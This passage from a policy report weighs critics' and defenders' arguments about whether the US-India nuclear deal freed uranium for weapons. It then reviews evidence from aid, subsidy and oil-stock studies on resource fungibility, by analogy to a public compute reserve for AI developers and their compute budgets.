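Unlike such a country, India had uranium mines, reactors that could make either electricity or weapons plutonium, and facilities closed to inspectors. Harvey notes that India might even count as a non-nuclear-weapon state for the Angarsk reserve, because the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that tested a weapon before 1967. But the reserve also requires the IAEA to certify that it has accounted for all the nuclear material in the recipient country, and India does not allow such an accounting.

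### The charge against the US-India deal

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that their countries would cooperate on civil nuclear power. India had tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998 and had never joined the NPT. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members include most exporters of nuclear goods, therefore barred uranium sales to India. Under a plan of March 2006, India offered to place 14 of its 22 existing and planned power reactors under inspection and leave the other eight uninspected. The group exempted India from its rule in September 2008, which allowed uranium imports to begin.

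The critics' argument depended on India having too little uranium for both electricity and bombs. Cirincione, then at the Center for American Progress, said imports could raise India's output from between six and ten bombs a year to several dozen. Kimball (2006), in *Impact Of The U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal On India's Fissile Production Capacity*, put India's uranium output at about 300 tonnes a year, almost two-thirds of what its reactors and weapons programme needed. Old stocks covered the rest. Kimball, who directed the Arms Control Association, also cited an Indian official who had told the BBC that the country's fuel would last only until the end of 2006.

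Sokolski, of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, made a similar case in National Review in June 2006. He also pointed to harm outside India, reporting that Pakistan had already announced plans to increase its own military production.

Tellis (2006) gave the most detailed reply in *Atoms for War?*, a Carnegie Endowment report. He called the critics' claim the "fungibility" thesis and calculated how much uranium each part of India's programme used. CIRUS and Dhruva, the two reactors that made weapons plutonium, needed 31 to 38 tonnes a year, compared with 478 tonnes for the power reactors that ran on domestic uranium.

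| Tonnes of uranium a year | National Review | Kimball | Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic output | 300 | about 300 | 301 to 401 |
| Need for electricity | 300 | no separate figure | 478 |
| Need for weapons or other military use | 150 | no separate figure | 31 |
| Total need | 450 | a little over 450 | 509 |
| Shortfall | 150 | over 150 | 108 to 208 |

The two sides largely agreed on the shortfall. Their annual figures differ mainly in how much uranium the military programme used. Sokolski put it at 150 tonnes, almost five times Tellis's 31, though his figure is for military facilities and may cover more than the two weapons reactors.

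The split determines what India would have cut. If the weapons reactors needed only 31 tonnes, India could have supplied them in full from an output of 300 tonnes and let its power stations take the whole shortage. Some evidence suggests that it did. Tellis quotes India's Planning Commission, which reported that nuclear plants ran at 73.7% of capacity in 2003–04, down from 79.4% two years earlier, mainly because they lacked fuel. Weapons production had risen since 1998.

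### Ore in the ground and uranium from the mill

Tellis's central claim was that India had enough uranium for both its power reactors and its weapons. The government put its reserves at 78,000 tonnes. Fuelling all the natural-uranium power reactors that India had or was building, along with its weapons reactors, until the end of their lives would take less than 15,000 tonnes. Tellis also considered a much larger weapons programme, in which India used a quarter of the core of each of the eight uninspected power reactors to make weapons plutonium, enough for more than 2,000 bombs. The entire nuclear programme would then need 26,000 to 36,000 tonnes, still less than the roughly 41,000 that Tellis expected India to recover from its best-established deposits.

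Sokolski answered that this uranium was still in unmined, low-grade ore, not in "some neat pile above ground". Extracting and processing it cost about five times as much as buying uranium abroad, and plans for new mines had met fierce protests.

Tellis's own figures show how slow the process was. India's only uranium mill could handle 2,090 tonnes of ore a day. If it ran 300 days a year on ore containing 0.06% uranium and recovered 80% of the metal, its output would be:

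2,090 × 300 × 0.0006 × 0.8 = about 301 tonnes a year

At that rate, India would need about 260 years to process 78,000 tonnes. The eight reactors in Tellis's larger weapons programme would use about 800 tonnes a year once all of them were running, more than two and a half times what the mill could produce.

Both sides were therefore right about different quantities. The critics based their case on how much uranium India mined and milled each year, while Tellis based his on how much was in the ground. Annual production is the better guide for the years just after the deal, because reactors cannot run on ore and milling capacity limited the supply. Uranium reserves matter more over several decades, provided India builds the mines and mills. Tellis accepted that there was a shortage but blamed it on government decisions in the early 1990s, and he expected new mills to end it within several years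 with or without the deal. Anyone estimating how much compute a reserve frees for an AI developer could make a similar mistake by confusing chips on order with chips in operation.

The shortage also weakens the critics' case in one respect, because some of the imported fuel would go to reactors that would otherwise have run at reduced power, and this part frees no domestic uranium. Suppose India imported 300 tonnes a year, roughly what its newly inspected reactors would need. On Tellis's figures, 108 to 208 tonnes would make up the shortfall, an additionality of 0.36 to 0.69. The other 92 to 192 tonnes would free the same amount of domestic uranium for other uses. That is three to six times what the weapons reactors used, though this rough estimate leaves out new mines and new reactors.

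### How many more weapons the uranium could make

Tellis estimated that CIRUS and Dhruva were already running about as hard as their age and design allowed, so they could not have used this extra uranium. To turn it into bombs, India would have had to build another reactor for the purpose or convert some of its power reactors.

Converting a power reactor takes a great deal of uranium, because the fuel must come out early. Operators who want electricity leave the fuel in until each tonne has produced about 6,700 megawatt-days of heat. Those who want weapons-grade plutonium remove it after about 1,000, before too much of the plutonium turns into less suitable forms. A 220-megawatt Indian reactor produces about 202,500 megawatt-days of heat a year, so its annual fuel needs are:

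- For electricity: 202,500 ÷ 6,700 = about 30 tonnes
- For weapons-grade plutonium: 202,500 ÷ 1,000 = about 203 tonnes

The converted reactor would make about 178 kg of plutonium a year, enough for nearly 30 simple weapons at 6 kg each. It would also need 173 tonnes more uranium than before. Imports made the greatest difference in this scenario, since India could hardly spare that much from an output of 300 tonnes.

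Tellis thought this unlikely for practical reasons. The refuelling machines would have to work at nearly five times their normal pace, and they already broke down often. At normal refuelling rates, the reactor would lose about 85% of its electricity output, in a country with severe power shortages. Using only a quarter of the core would be easier, but the machines would still have to work two and a half times as fast as usual to produce about 45 kg of plutonium a year.

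Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006) took the possibility more seriously. In a July 2006 draft of *Fissile Materials in South Asia and the Implications of the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal*, they estimated that India could make an extra 60 to 100 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year in its power reactors. They concluded that, in total, India could go from about seven weapons' worth of plutonium a year to 40 or 50.

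Most of that increase, however, did not depend on freed uranium. The draft attributed 130 to 140 kg a year to a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more plutonium than it consumes. India was already building it, outside inspection, and intended to fuel it with plutonium from used reactor fuel, so it could have run the breeder for weapons without importing any uranium. A critic could fairly say that the United States should have insisted on inspecting the breeder, but that is an objection to the terms of the deal, not to the redirection of India's own uranium. The part of the increase that did depend on freed uranium would be enough for 12 to 20 weapons a year, at 5 kg of plutonium each.

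These figures describe what India could do, but its actual choices depended on how many weapons it wanted. In the model, this corresponds to p, the share of freed resources that goes to the use the supplier fears. Tellis argued that p was low. India's plants could reprocess at least 250 tonnes of used fuel a year but separated far less weapons plutonium than that capacity allowed, which suggested that India was choosing a modest arsenal. Tellis estimated that in 2006 India had enough plutonium for 65 to 91 simple weapons.

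K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board, wrote in December 2005 that India should build up its deterrent as fast as possible. He advised it to list as many power reactors as it could as civilian, run them on imported fuel and "conserve our native uranium fuel for weapons-grade plutonium production". Kimball gave this remark great weight. The remark is good evidence that strategists in New Delhi understood the opportunity, but Subrahmanyam no longer held his post, and India's official policy remained a "minimum credible deterrent" of unspecified size.

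### Would the objection forbid all trade?

Sokolski and others also argued that freeing India's uranium for weapons would violate Article I of the NPT, which forbids nuclear-weapon states to assist other countries' weapons programmes "in any way". Tellis replied that this reading would forbid all trade with India, because all resources in a modern economy are fungible to some extent. He said that even sales of oil or clean-coal technology would reduce India's need for nuclear power and leave it more uranium for bombs.

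This is a persuasive answer to the legal claim. The NPT requires inspection of the nuclear goods that a country supplies, and Canada, China, France, Russia and the United States had all sold fuel for inspected Indian reactors without anyone treating the sales as assistance to a weapons programme. A rule that counted every indirect benefit would also be impossible to apply.

But the argument shows only that some redirection is unavoidable, not how much a particular sale causes. Imported uranium could replace Indian uranium tonne for tonne. India could not readily turn money from ordinary trade into more uranium, because the suppliers' group barred it from buying any and new mines took years to open. Coal plants would have freed uranium only if India had then run its reactors less, but India was short of electricity and would more likely have run both. A supplier can therefore accept that all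 help is somewhat fungible and still treat the scarcest input differently from the rest.

Tellis's two main arguments also rest on different assumptions. If India already had all the uranium it could want for weapons, imports would free nothing of military value. The comparison with coal and oil matters only if some uranium was scarce.

### Safeguards on a facility and safeguards on a country

The NPT usually guards against misuse through inspection, which takes two forms. Under facility-specific safeguards, the IAEA inspects a particular reactor and the fuel that goes into it. Under full-scope (or comprehensive) safeguards, it inspects all the nuclear material in a country. According to Tellis, the treaty requires only facility-specific safeguards for supply to countries outside it. The United States made full-scope safeguards a condition of its exports in 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers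 Group did the same in 1992. The 2008 exemption released India from that condition.

Facility-specific safeguards can show that imported uranium stayed in the reactor for which India bought it, but not what happened to the domestic uranium it replaced. They are like a supply-only condition on a compute reserve, while full-scope safeguards are like a whole-developer condition.

Subrahmanyam saw that putting more reactors under inspection could even free more uranium. Each 220-megawatt reactor that became eligible for imported uranium no longer needed its 30 tonnes of Indian uranium a year. But it could also no longer be used to make weapons plutonium, so the net effect depended on whether India had a greater shortage of uranium or of reactors.

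Members of Congress sought a middle option between the two kinds of safeguards. Sokolski reported a proposal to bar India from using more domestic uranium for military purposes than it had before the deal. Kimball described an amendment by Senator Russell Feingold that would have required the president to determine that US help did not facilitate or encourage faster production of bomb material. Neither became a condition of the trade. Instead, the Hyde Act, the December 2006 US law that made the deal possible, required the president to report each year on whether imported uranium had affected India's rate of weapons production. A cap would have addressed redirection directly, but checking it would have required information from the facilities that India kept closed.

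Full-scope safeguards still allow a country to enrich uranium under inspection, and a country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003.

### India's plutonium and warheads after 2008

India began importing uranium from France, Russia and Kazakhstan in 2009. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries: India* now estimates that India has about 170 warheads and 0.7 ± 0.16 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. In 2006, Kimball estimated that India had 50 to 100 weapons.

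The increase looks like support for the critics, but India's arsenal would have grown without any imports. The 2006 draft by Mian and colleagues put India's stock of weapons-grade plutonium at about 500 kg. It expected CIRUS to add 45 kg before closing in 2010, and Dhruva to add 20 to 25 kg a year. If India had used only these two reactors from mid-2006 to early 2024, its stock would have reached:

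500 + 45 + 17.5 × (20 to 25) = about 900 to 980 kg

Even the top of the panel's range is lower than this. Dhruva alone would also have provided enough plutonium for four or five warheads a year, or about 70 to 90 over the period, which is enough to account for much of the growth in the arsenal. It therefore seems unlikely that India ran a large power reactor mainly for weapons, since one such reactor would have added more than 170 kg of plutonium a year.

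The comparison is rough because it combines estimates made by different methods, and because nobody outside India knows how many hours the Dhruva reactor ran. The 2006 figure may also have been too high. Tellis thought at the time that a stock of about 390 to 420 kg was more likely. Starting from that stock would lower the projection to between 785 and 900 kg, which overlaps with the top of the panel's range.

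The breeder, which accounted for most of the increase predicted in the 2006 draft, was due to be ready in 2010, but India only began loading its fuel in March 2024. The critics' largest forecast went unfulfilled for years because construction was delayed, which is little evidence of whether India would have used the breeder for weapons.

India could also use freed uranium for purposes other than plutonium and warheads. Kimball had warned that India might expand its enrichment programme. The panel reports that India is now expanding the plant that enriches uranium mainly for its nuclear submarines, and estimates the country's stock of highly enriched uranium at 5.7 tonnes, give or take 2. Natural uranium that India no longer needs for power stations could feed that plant. No public evidence shows that this has happened because of the imports, but a count of warheads alone would not detect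 it. India may also have kept some of its freed uranium in the ground or in storage for a larger weapons programme later.

### Whether assured fuel has led countries to forgo enrichment

Harvey says that countries build enrichment plants partly because they fear a politically motivated cutoff of fuel. Recent cases provide only limited evidence that a supply guarantee will stop them from building these plants.

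The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example of a country that gave up enrichment. It did so in its own law and in a 2009 agreement with the United States, and it buys fuel for its four reactors abroad. The law and the agreement both came before either fuel bank opened, so the banks cannot have caused them. The Emirates could already buy from several willing suppliers in a working commercial market, and it strongly wanted US cooperation. The agreement also lets it ask for new terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal. Its commitment therefore depends partly on what its neighbours obtain, which a fuel guarantee cannot control.

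Iran shows that a guarantee may achieve little when trust is low or fuel is not the main motive. After the 1979 revolution, Germany stopped work on Iran's Bushehr power station, the United States cut off fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and Iran never received uranium that it believed France owed it. Russia later finished Bushehr and supplied its fuel, yet Iran went on enriching, eventually to 60%, far above what a power station needs. Harvey predicted in 2010 that the Angarsk reserve would not persuade Iran to scrap its plants, and noted that Iran was ineligible anyway because of its safeguards violations.

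Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal*, from 2026, reports that negotiators were discussing what to do with Iran's remaining enriched uranium and that Kazakhstan had come up as a possible custodian. Moving the stockpile abroad would leave Iran with less uranium that it could quickly turn into a weapon, but would not settle whether Iran could still enrich more.

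South Korea has relied on imported enriched uranium for decades and runs one of the world's largest fleets of reactors, but its government wants the option to enrich. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to US law and the two countries' existing nuclear agreement. It had taken American restrictions as well as a long record of reliable supply to keep South Korea from building an enrichment plant, and the two together did not end its interest in enrichment.

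We cannot isolate the effect of a guarantee from these cases. Countries that never wanted to enrich uranium are the most likely to accept assured fuel instead, so the guarantee may have little to do with their decision not to enrich. A fuel bank seems most likely to change the plans of a country that wants nuclear power, fears losing its fuel supply and has no other strong reason to enrich. There may be few such countries.

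Statistical studies have reached competing conclusions on the broader question of whether civil nuclear programmes make weapons more likely. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. It found that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk.

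Nicholas Miller concluded in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that the link between nuclear power and weapons is overstated. He agreed that a power programme adds to a country's technical ability. But he argued that it also attracts attention from foreign intelligence services, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and that it gives the country more to lose from sanctions if its reactors depend on foreign suppliers.

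The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Fuhrmann counted many kinds of cooperation, including research reactors and training, whereas Miller looked at countries with nuclear energy programmes. Neither measured how much domestic material countries freed up by importing. Fuhrmann's result may also partly reflect that some countries sought civil help because they already wanted weapons. Miller's mechanism is more relevant to a fuel bank, which sells finished fuel without the training or equipment that builds technical ability. A country that relies on imported fuel could lose its supply if it pursues weapons.

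## What aid, subsidies and public stockpiles show about redirection

Nobody could observe how much uranium India's power stations would have used without imports. Economists who study whether aid for schools makes a government spend more on schools also can't observe what it would have spent without the aid, but they have far more cases to study. They have found that some recipients redirected nearly all of what they received and others almost none. For a compute reserve, the reasons for this difference matter more than the average.

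### How to measure additionality

If C₁ is the covered work a recipient did, C₀ the covered work it would have done at the same date without help, and D the draw, then additionality is:

a = (C₁ − C₀) / D

A supplier can observe C₁ and D but has to estimate C₀, and using last year's figure can mislead when demand is growing. Suppose a lab used 60 units of compute to serve customers last year. This year it draws 20 units from a reserve and uses 90 in total. Covered work has risen by 30 units, so the reserve seems to have added more than the supplier provided (a = 1.5). But if growing demand would have brought the lab to 82 units without the reserve, the reserve added only 8, and a is 0.4.

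Comparing the lab's total before and after can also make a useful reserve look useless. If the total fell from 60 units to 50 but would have fallen to 35 without the reserve, this comparison gives −0.5, while the true figure is 0.75.

Aid donors have long looked at a government's past budgets and required it to spend the aid on top of that level, according to *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998). But a government's own revenue varies a lot from year to year, and when those changes are large relative to the aid, the government can meet the requirement and still redirect the money. The problem would be worse for an AI company growing as fast as Anthropic, because its compute use in 2025 would be almost useless for estimating what it would have used in 2026 without a reserve.

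Incomplete accounts can make redirection look larger than it is. If a donor hires teachers for a poor country and pays them directly, the cost never passes through the education ministry's budget. A researcher who counts it as aid and looks for a matching rise in the ministry's spending will find none, and may conclude that the ministry cut its own spending by the full amount. Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, separated this kind of aid from aid that does go through the budget, and estimated less redirection in education and health than many earlier studies had. Technical cooperation, the largest part of aid to both sectors, displaced little or no government spending. A lab's records may similarly leave out work that runs on a supplier's machines, so the supplier would need to know what the lab's totals include before drawing conclusions from them.

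### Aid for particular sectors

Early studies of single countries reached opposite conclusions. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Pack and Pack, 1990) found that Indonesia largely spent aid as donors intended. The government did not use the aid to collect less tax or to cover running costs unrelated to development. *Foreign Aid and the Question of Fungibility* (Pack and Pack, 1993) found that the Dominican Republic had shifted aid between categories, against its donors' intentions.

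Even the Indonesian result is open to dispute. *Aid and fiscal behaviour in Indonesia* (Sugema and Chowdhury, 2005) found that aid for development projects also raised the government's routine spending, which suggests that the aid freed money for other uses. A supplier could not safely assume that a recipient that used help as intended in one period would do so in another.

Feyzioglu and colleagues looked for a more general pattern in annual data from 1971 to 1990. They first asked whether aid raised total government spending at all, since a government can also use it to cut taxes. In a sample of 38 countries, a dollar of aid raised spending by only 33 cents. In a smaller sample of 14 countries with better data, the figure was 95 cents. *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* gives an estimate of 90 cents for African countries. The choice of countries therefore mattered a great deal. (For a lab,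 the equivalent of a tax cut would be to rent fewer chips and keep the money.)

They then examined individual sectors in the 14 countries. Data on grants by sector were not available, so they used low-interest loans that donors had earmarked for a purpose. They compared how much spending on a sector changed with each extra dollar of these loans and with each extra dollar of the government's other money. If the two changes are the same, the earmark made no difference.

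| Sector | Extra spending on the sector per dollar of earmarked loans | Extra spending on the sector per dollar of other money |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and communication | $0.92 | $0.10 |
| Energy | $0.36 | $0.01 |
| Agriculture | −$0.05 | $0.03 |

The first column of figures shows additionality. Governments spent almost all of the transport loans on transport, but loans for agriculture added nothing to spending on agriculture. Feyzioglu and colleagues suggest this is because donors often required governments to pay a significant part of a transport project themselves, and because transport projects are large and indivisible. If a government had no plans to build a bridge, it has no bridge budget to cut when it receives a loan for one.

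The estimates are fragile, however. Those for education and health were too imprecise to rule out either full redirection or none. Estimating all the sectors together put the redirected share of energy loans at 0.92 with one set of spending data and about 45 with another, although the share cannot sensibly exceed 1. The contrast between transport and agriculture is more informative than any single estimate.

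*Military Spending and Official Development Assistance in Recipient States* (Tian and Lopes da Silva, 2020) cites a University of Washington study which found that governments cut their own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14 for every dollar of health aid they received. That puts additionality between 0.57 and −0.14. The researchers could rarely tell where the savings went. A compute supplier would have the same difficulty, because evidence that a lab's own chips have been freed up doesn't show that the lab is using them to train a dangerous model.

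### Rural roads in Vietnam

Researchers can estimate C₀ better when a project reaches some places and not others. They compare the change in places that received the project with the change over the same period in places that did not, a method called difference in differences. This cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as national economic growth.

The World Bank financed a project in Vietnam to repair 5,000 kilometres of district and commune roads. *Do donors get what they paid for?* (van de Walle and Cratty, 2005) measured kilometres of road instead of budgets, so creative accounting could not hide whether local governments had redirected their own money. A simple difference-in-differences estimate suggested that the project had added almost nothing to the length of road repaired, as if local governments had withdrawn their own money completely. But officials had not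 picked the project areas at random, and much of the apparent displacement disappeared once the study controlled better for how they chose them.

Van de Walle and Mu (2007), in *Fungibility and the flypaper effect of project aid*, matched areas covered by a World Bank road project with similar areas elsewhere. The project led to less road repair than the Bank had intended, but project areas built more new roads. Spending on other kinds of infrastructure did not change, according to the World Bank's *How do we know we get what we pay for?*. Local governments had moved money from repairs to new roads but kept it within the roads budget. Economists call this a flypaper effect because the money sticks to the sector it was given for.

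Comparing recipients with non-recipients can also understate the effect of aid. The World Bank post describes a study by Adam Wagstaff of health aid to selected Vietnamese provinces. The health ministry had announced from the start that it would send more of its own money to the provinces the donor left out. Both groups therefore gained from the aid, and a comparison between them would have missed part of its effect. Similarly, if labs with access to a compute reserve rented fewer chips on the open market, labs without access could rent more, and comparing the two groups would miss part of the reserve's effect.

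### Aid and military spending

Aid donors' greatest fear about the money their aid frees is that recipients will spend it on their armies. The OECD's definition of official development assistance excludes military aid, so any effect on a recipient's army must come through freed money, as Collier explained in *War and military expenditure in developing countries and their consequences for development* (2006). Research on this effect estimates the amount that reaches the unwanted use for each unit supplied, which is p(1 − a) in the model for AI labs.

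Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, the best-known researchers on whether aid leaks into military spending, changed their answer. In *Military Expenditure* (2002), they used data on up to 161 countries from 1960 to 1999, averaged over five-year periods, and controlled for wars, neighbours' armies, income and democracy. An extra dollar of aid was associated with 0.2 cents of extra military spending, with a margin of error of about 6 cents either way. They concluded that donors had been "fully successful" in preventing leakage. Donors could not stop governments from moving money between, say, schools and farms, but they watched military budgets closely and pressed governments to hold them down.

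Collier and Hoeffler (2007), in *Unintended Consequences*, reported instead that aid is an important determinant of military spending. Langlotz and Potrafke (2019), in *Does Development Aid Increase Military Expenditure?*, give the size of the effect: when aid rises by one percentage point of GDP, military spending rises by about 3.3%. Countries in the 2002 data spent an average of 3.4% of GDP on their armed forces, so this is equivalent to:

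0.033 × 3.4 = about 0.11 percentage points of GDP

On this estimate, about 11 cents of each dollar of aid ends up in military budgets.

The answer changed because the later paper dealt with reverse causation. Donors may cut aid to a government that is building up its army. In a simple comparison, that would hide any increase in military spending that aid causes. Collier and Hoeffler therefore used only the part of aid predicted by a recipient's political, cultural and geographic closeness to the main donors. Such a predictor, which economists call an instrument, works only if it affects military spending solely through aid.

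Langlotz and Potrafke doubt that the instrument affects military spending only through aid. A country close to a powerful donor may expect protection and so keep a smaller army, whatever aid it receives. This flaw would make the estimate too low, but it shows that the instrument captured more than the effect of aid. Tian and Lopes da Silva add that five-year averages obscure the order of events, since a government is more likely to respond to the previous year's aid.

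Langlotz and Potrafke instead estimated the effect of aid on military spending from changes in aid caused by donor countries' politics. When a donor's government is a coalition of many parties, each wants money for its favourite projects, so total spending rises and the aid budget rises with it. Countries that receive aid from that donor every year gain more from the increase than countries that receive it only occasionally, and neither group helped cause it. Using data from 124 recipient countries between 1975 and 2012, they estimated that each dollar of aid raised military spending by 5 to 24 cents.

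That result depended on Liberia, which in 1994, during its first civil war, spent about 30% of its GDP on its armed forces and received aid worth 27% of GDP. Without Liberia, the estimate was still positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Aid still raised military spending in countries that depended heavily on it, and there was weaker evidence of the same effect in countries at war. Earlier work that Langlotz and Potrafke review also found a link between US aid and military spending in eight major recipients, although it measured only a correlation.

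Langlotz and Potrafke also found that aid from one group of donors, which includes France, Germany and Japan, raised military spending in the same year by between 26 and 98 cents for each dollar of aid, even when Liberia was excluded. Aid from the United States, Britain and similar donors had no such effect. These donors send more of their aid through charities and other bodies outside the recipient's government, which might explain the difference. But when Langlotz and Potrafke sorted donors by how much aid they sent this way, neither of the new groups showed a clear effect.

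War complicates all these comparisons because a country at war needs both a larger army and more aid, so military spending and aid can rise together without aid paying for the military. Tian and Lopes da Silva examined 93 aid recipients from 2008 to 2017 and found that armed conflict accounted for much of the link between aid and military spending in low-income countries.

Feyzioglu and colleagues found no evidence that governments diverted loans to defence, but their study could not have detected a diversion of the size that Collier and Hoeffler later reported. The 14 governments spent about 11 cents of each extra dollar of their other money on defence, so if they had treated aid the same way, defence would have gained about 11 cents per dollar of aid. But the margin of error for transport loans was about 50 cents either way.

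The same figure helps explain why little aid seems to leak into military spending. Governments have many other things to spend money on, so even a dollar with no effective restrictions may add only 11 cents to defence. A small leak is therefore poor evidence that donors' controls work. It is also a poor guide to what AI companies would do with freed resources, because they have far fewer uses for spare chips than governments have for spare money.

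Even a small leak can have a larger effect if rivals respond. In the 2002 paper, a country raised its military spending by about 0.6 percentage points of GDP for each percentage point its neighbours spent. If something raises military spending across a whole neighbourhood, each country then reacts to the others, and the total increase is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.603), or about 2.5 times the original one. A leak of 11 cents would become about 28 cents. Neighbours may just be copying each other, and nobody has estimated a similar multiplier for AI labs. But a reserve that frees compute at one lab could lead its competitors to train more.

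### Food benefits and the power of a label

Hastings and Shapiro's study of US food benefits is the best evidence that a label can change what recipients do. They followed the purchases of nearly half a million regular customers of a grocery chain from 2006 to 2012. To separate the effects of the benefits from those of other changes in customers' lives, they looked at what happened when households joined the programme, when their eligibility periods ran out and when new laws raised benefits for everyone at once.

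Savings on petrol served as the comparison with cash, because a household that drives has more money left for everything else when petrol becomes cheaper. Households spent a little over half of each dollar of benefits on extra food, but at most about a tenth of each dollar saved on petrol. They also became less careful with their food money once they received benefits, using fewer coupons and buying fewer of the cheaper store brands. They seem to have kept a separate mental budget for food.

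Even so, nearly half of each dollar of benefits ended up paying for other things, and this is a favourable case. Each family managed a small budget without paid staff to find better uses for the money, whereas a large AI company employs people to do that with its compute.

### Research subsidies to companies

Companies that receive public money for research are a closer comparison to AI developers. In *The Effectiveness of R&D Subsidies*, Dimos and Pugh (2016) combined the results of 52 studies published since 2000, correcting for publication bias and for differences in the studies' samples and methods. They rejected the view that subsidies crowd out companies' own research spending, but found no evidence that subsidies increase that spending substantially.

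This sounds like a low value of a, but researchers on subsidies use the word differently. For them, additionality means that a company spends more of its own money because of the subsidy. Suppose a company that spends $100 on research receives a subsidy of $20:

- If its total research spending stays at $100, the subsidy has crowded out $20 of its own money, and a is 0.
- If the total rises to $120, there is no crowding out and no additionality in the researchers' sense, but a is 1.
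- If the total rises to $125, the company has added $5 of its own, and a is 1.25.

The review's average therefore suggests that *a* is somewhere near 1, much higher than for food benefits or most kinds of aid. But many of the underlying studies record only whether a company received a subsidy, not how much. They can show that total research spending rose, which rules out complete crowding out, but a company could still have withdrawn part of its own money.

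These subsidies would also probably produce better results than a compute reserve. Agencies often pay only part of a project's cost and try to choose projects that companies would not pursue on their own. Many recipients are small companies that have trouble borrowing, so a grant lets them do research they could not otherwise afford. A reserve for serving existing customers, by contrast, would support work that a leading AI developer already does and has strong reasons to continue.

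### Public oil stocks and private ones

The closest parallel to the shrinking of a developer's buffer is in oil, where governments and companies both hold stocks against a disruption.

Suppose oil normally costs $60 a barrel, there is a 10% chance each year of a disruption that would raise the price to $200, and storing a barrel for a year costs $10. A trader who stores a barrel can expect to gain 10% of the $140 price rise, or $14, so storage is profitable. As traders store more, they make a future shortage less severe. They stop when the expected price in a disruption has fallen to $160, because the expected gain is then $10, the same as the storage cost.

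Now suppose the government buys its own stock of oil and promises to release it in a disruption. The expected price falls below $160, so storing oil loses money, and traders sell their stocks until the expected price returns to $160. In this simple case, each public barrel displaces one private barrel until the traders have none left to sell. If traders doubt that the government will release its oil promptly, they will sell less.

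*The Roles of Public and Private Storage in Managing Oil Import Disruptions* (Wright and Williams, 1982) models this problem more fully, with disruptions that strike at random and companies that choose their stocks knowing the government's policy. In the model, public stocks displaced private ones. Companies also stored less if they expected the government to cap prices in an emergency, since a cap would remove the profit from storage. That expectation gives a government a reason to hold oil itself, although a credible promise not to cap prices might be a better remedy. An AI developer might similarly keep less spare compute if it expected the government to requisition it in a crisis.

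US history does not fit one-for-one displacement of private oil stocks by public ones. The Strategic Petroleum Reserve grew from about 7 million barrels at the end of 1977 to about 493 million at the end of 1985, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Over the same period, companies' own stocks of crude oil fell only from about 340 million barrels to 320 million. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show what companies would have stored without the reserve. But if public oil had displaced private oil barrel for barrel, companies would otherwise have held about 800 million barrels by the end of 1985, which is hard to believe.

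A likely reason is that companies need much of their oil to keep pipelines full and refineries running, so however large the public reserve is, they can cut only the stock they hold for emergencies. An AI developer can likewise cut only its emergency buffer, but its motive for holding one is different. Oil traders store less because public oil lowers the profit from selling in a shortage, whereas a developer keeps a buffer to protect its own service.

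### What carries over to large AI developers

The Vietnamese road case is probably the most useful guide to how a lab would behave. Local governments moved money easily between repairing roads and building them, but kept it out of other sectors. Serving customers and training models are more like road repair and road building than like separate sectors, because they use much of the same hardware and often have the same managers. A flypaper effect might therefore keep freed compute inside the company but still let the company use it for training.

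The contrast between transport and agriculture loans should also apply to compute reserves. Outside support adds more when it pays for something large that the recipient would not otherwise have done than when it pays for a share of the recipient's routine work. A reserve for a new public service would therefore add more than one that takes over part of a lab's existing customer traffic.

A shortage of compute could raise or lower additionality. A lab that is turning customers away can use a draw to serve them, much as India could use some of its imported uranium in reactors that were short of fuel. But the lab's research teams are also short of compute, and managers who had been protecting customers at the expense of training might use the opportunity to move compute back to training. The evidence on households and aid-receiving governments doesn't show which need a lab would meet first.

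The averages are less useful. The reserve's recipients would be a handful of very large companies, and one of them could dominate the outcome, as Liberia dominated the estimates for military spending. The research subsidies in Dimos and Pugh's review went to many companies that were far smaller and more short of money. The estimate of 11 cents per dollar for military spending depends on how governments divide their budgets, so it cannot be used to estimate the share of freed compute that a lab would put into risky training.

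These studies do not support a range for a lab's additionality (a) narrower than 0 to 1. Estimates near both ends come from credible programmes, and a few fall outside that range. The uncertainty has a large effect on the result. In the earlier example, where a lab drew 20 units, put half of its freed compute into risky training and cut its buffer by 10 units, risky training rises by 6 units if a is 0.9 and by 15 if a is 0.

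## Where AI developers would put freed compute

Several AI developers have recently disclosed part of their compute budgets, mostly because they were selling shares to the public. Their figures give a rough idea of how much freed compute a lab would put into training, although no company reports how much of its training is risky.

### How developers divide their compute

Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus is the most informative source. Tom's Hardware reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year, at most 27% of it on serving paying customers. Up to 7% went to free use of Claude, and the rest, at least 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

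Only a minority of research compute goes into final training runs, which produce the models that companies release. Before a final run, developers run experiments at various sizes, generate synthetic data and train models that the public never sees. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026), who work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry's computing power, compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

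| Developer and period | Disclosed by the company | Estimated by others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Total compute $2.33 billion; serving customers $1.02 billion | Training, research and internal use at least $1.20 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Total compute $8.95 billion; serving customers $2.38 billion | Training, research and internal use at least $5.93 billion |
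| OpenAI, 2024 | – | Research compute about $5 billion, of which final training runs 9.6% |
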